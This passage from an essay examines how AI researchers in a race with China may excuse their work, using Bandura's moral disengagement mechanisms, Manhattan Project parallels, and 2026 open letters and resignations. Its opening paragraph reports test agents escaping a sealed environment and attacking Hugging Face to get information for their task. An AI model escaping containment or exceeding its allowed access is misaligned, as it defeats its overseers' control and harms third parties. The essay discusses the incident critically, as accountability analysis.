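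AI also gives researchers something new to blame. In July 2026, according to War on the Rocks, OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The agents got out and attacked the company Hugging Face to obtain information for their task. An engineer could blame the agents for that attack, whereas nobody could have blamed the Hiroshima bomb for the bombing. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes shifting responsibility onto AI as a "quasi-actor" in its framework of how accountability gets lost. The excuse is partly true, since nobody ordered the attack. But people set the task and built the environment, and War on the Rocks holds OpenAI's staff responsible for not containing the agents.

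The harm from an accident could also fall on the researcher's own country, including his family. On Bandura's account this should make him more careful, because those victims are neither distant nor foreign. The risk of an accident also weakens the comparison with the rival, because it matters less who builds the system first if nobody knows how to control it. In the earlier invented example where the rival had an even chance whatever this country did, building would become the worse choice if the harm from this country's sole possession rose from 20 to above 40.

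A researcher could reply that his own side would be more careful than the rival. That may be a good reason to want his side to win, but only if its lead is large enough to let it slow down for safety. He can check this better than most of his claims by seeing whether his managers ever delay work for safety reasons.

AI differs again in its expected benefits. A hydrogen bomb has few uses apart from deterring or killing people, while one AI system might both help design medicines and attack computer networks. A researcher can therefore hope to save lives whatever the rival does, and can even see delay as harmful, because some patients will die before the cures arrive. But according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), after years of such promises, Americans can fairly ask which diseases AI has cured. The expected benefits are a reason to build AI but not to build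 it secretly, since doctors can't use a classified medicine.

Researchers may also regard AI as inevitable, which *No One to Blame* lists as another way of losing accountability. Oppenheimer called the bomb an "organic necessity", and inevitability is somewhat more plausible for AI because so many companies are working on it. By contrast, an opinion article in Common Dreams uses the Manhattan Project to argue that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a serious responsibility. Both views could be partly right, since someone who can't prevent a technology may still affect when it arrives and how safe it is.

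### One researcher's defence, clause by clause

Suppose a researcher on a secret American project explains himself to an old friend. His explanation is invented, but each part resembles something that weapons scientists, officials or AI developers have said.

> "I used to think nobody should build this until we knew how to control it. But the Chinese are a year behind us at most, and it would be far worse if they got there first. They're the ones who won't slow down. The director sees the intelligence and I don't, so it's his decision whether we carry on. I only work on the memory system anyway. We've had some off-task behaviour in testing, but nobody's been hurt. And if it works, it'll keep my kids safe."

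| What he says | Mechanism it may express | What his friend could ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody should build this until we knew how to control it" | None; this is his standard | Do you still think so? |
| "The Chinese are a year behind us at most" | None yet; this is a factual claim | How do you know? |
| "It would be far worse if they got there first" | Advantageous comparison | What if neither of you can control it? |
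| "They're the ones who won't slow down" | Attribution of blame | Has anyone offered to slow down with them? |
| "It's his decision whether we carry on" | Displacement of responsibility | Does he know what you know about the risks? |
| "I only work on the memory system" | Diffusion of responsibility | Would the system work without it? |
| "Some off-task behaviour" | Euphemistic labeling | What did it actually do? |
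| "Nobody's been hurt" | Distortion of consequences | Was that the harm you used to worry about? |
| "It'll keep my kids safe" | Moral justification | Safe from China, or from the system too? |

Without the rival, the researcher could no longer make the claim about China, draw the comparison or assign the blame. He would also have less reason to defer to the director and would have to define "safe" differently. His remarks about the memory system, the off-task behaviour and the absence of injuries would not change. This example illustrates the ranking but is not evidence for it, because the statement was written to include nearly every mechanism. The statement leaves out dehumanization, which the defence does not need.

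He may be sincere. Perhaps he read persuasive intelligence and decided that an American system with weak controls was less dangerous than a Chinese one with none. But his original objection was about control, and he never returned to it. Everything he says about China concerns who will own the system. If his friend points this out and he explains what the project is doing about control, he has probably thought about it. If he repeats that China won't wait, the comparison looks more like an excuse.

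The friend could also ask the researcher what he would do if China stopped. If he says the work would have to continue because some other country might start, China was probably not his main reason.

### Open dissent in 2026

The rival-threat narrative does not seem to reliably prevent self-blame, since many AI company employees objected in 2026 despite having heard about the race for years. After the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that urged the industry to slow down, according to Townhall. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then called for slower progress in an essay, and Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders supported him within days.

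The signers evidently didn't think that the existence of a rival settled the matter. But asking the whole industry to slow down is easier than stopping work oneself, and someone can ask for it while believing that their own company would lose if it slowed down alone. The letter also followed an attack that had become public, so it may show how people react to a visible failure more than how they usually think.

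Some went further and left their companies. Gulf News reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused it of "not acting responsibly". War on the Rocks mentions other employees who resigned publicly to draw attention to the risks, but adds that the companies' leaders still decide which systems to release. Unlike Rotblat, those who left could explain their reasons at the time, so historians won't have to rely on what they remember forty years later.

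Alexandr Wang's statements also changed. In January 2025, as head of Scale AI, which sold AI services to the military, he bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In November 2026, by then Meta's chief AI officer, he warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He also asked the industry to reconsider its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. He may still think America must stay ahead, since he could consistently hold both views. But his later warning was about danger from the technology itself, which a comparison with China can't remove.

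The argument from rivals persists. Altman told OpenAI's staff in the autumn of 2026 that there were few workable proposals for limiting the speed of development and that the company couldn't risk losing ground to its competitors, according to Inc. Russia, citing The Information. Some employees had begun to doubt the company's safety strategy after three safety researchers left. OpenAI's competitors included other American companies, so the same reasoning can work without a hostile state. Trump answered calls for restraint by arguing that a slowdown could give China the advantage.

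### Why a secret project might hear less dissent

People who signed the letter could see that hundreds of colleagues agreed with them. On a compartmentalized project, a researcher might not know who else worked there, let alone who shared his doubts. Szilard could collect 70 signatures because the Chicago scientists already knew each other, but he could not show his petition to the public.

The letter also followed an incident that outsiders could discuss. If agents on a secret project broke into another government computer, the few people who knew might be forbidden to tell the team that built the agents. Some researchers would then be reassured by a record that looked clean because nobody had told them about the failures.

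Leaving a secret state project would also be harder than leaving an AI company. Someone who resigns from a company can criticize it in an interview and look for work at a competitor, but a researcher who leaves a classified project can't describe what worried him without risking prosecution, and may lose the security clearance his next job requires. Many company employees hold valuable shares, which have given them a financial reason to keep quiet but may also have made some of them rich enough to quit.

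A researcher who criticizes a state project may seem to be helping the enemy, rather than just opposing his employer as he would at a company. The government can put heavy pressure even on a company. According to War on the Rocks, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted uses of its models connected with autonomous weapons and surveillance. Courts found the label unlawful, which they could do because the dispute was public. An individual researcher whose objection was secret would have fewer people to appeal to.

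A secret project would probably also attract fewer people who thought the race was a mistake, and recruiters might not choose those who did apply. An outsider who heard no dissent couldn't tell whether the staff had persuaded themselves, had believed in the race from the start, or were privately worried but obeying the rules. Gusterson's scientists often thought about the ethics of their work without discussing it with colleagues, so silence would be poor evidence of moral disengagement.

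Secrecy might occasionally help researchers judge the threat, because one with a high clearance could learn more about the rival than any company employee can. Rotblat left after hearing intelligence about Germany's bomb project. An AI project that regularly briefed its researchers on the rival's real progress would let them test the main reason for their work, though some might leave if they learned that the rival was far behind.
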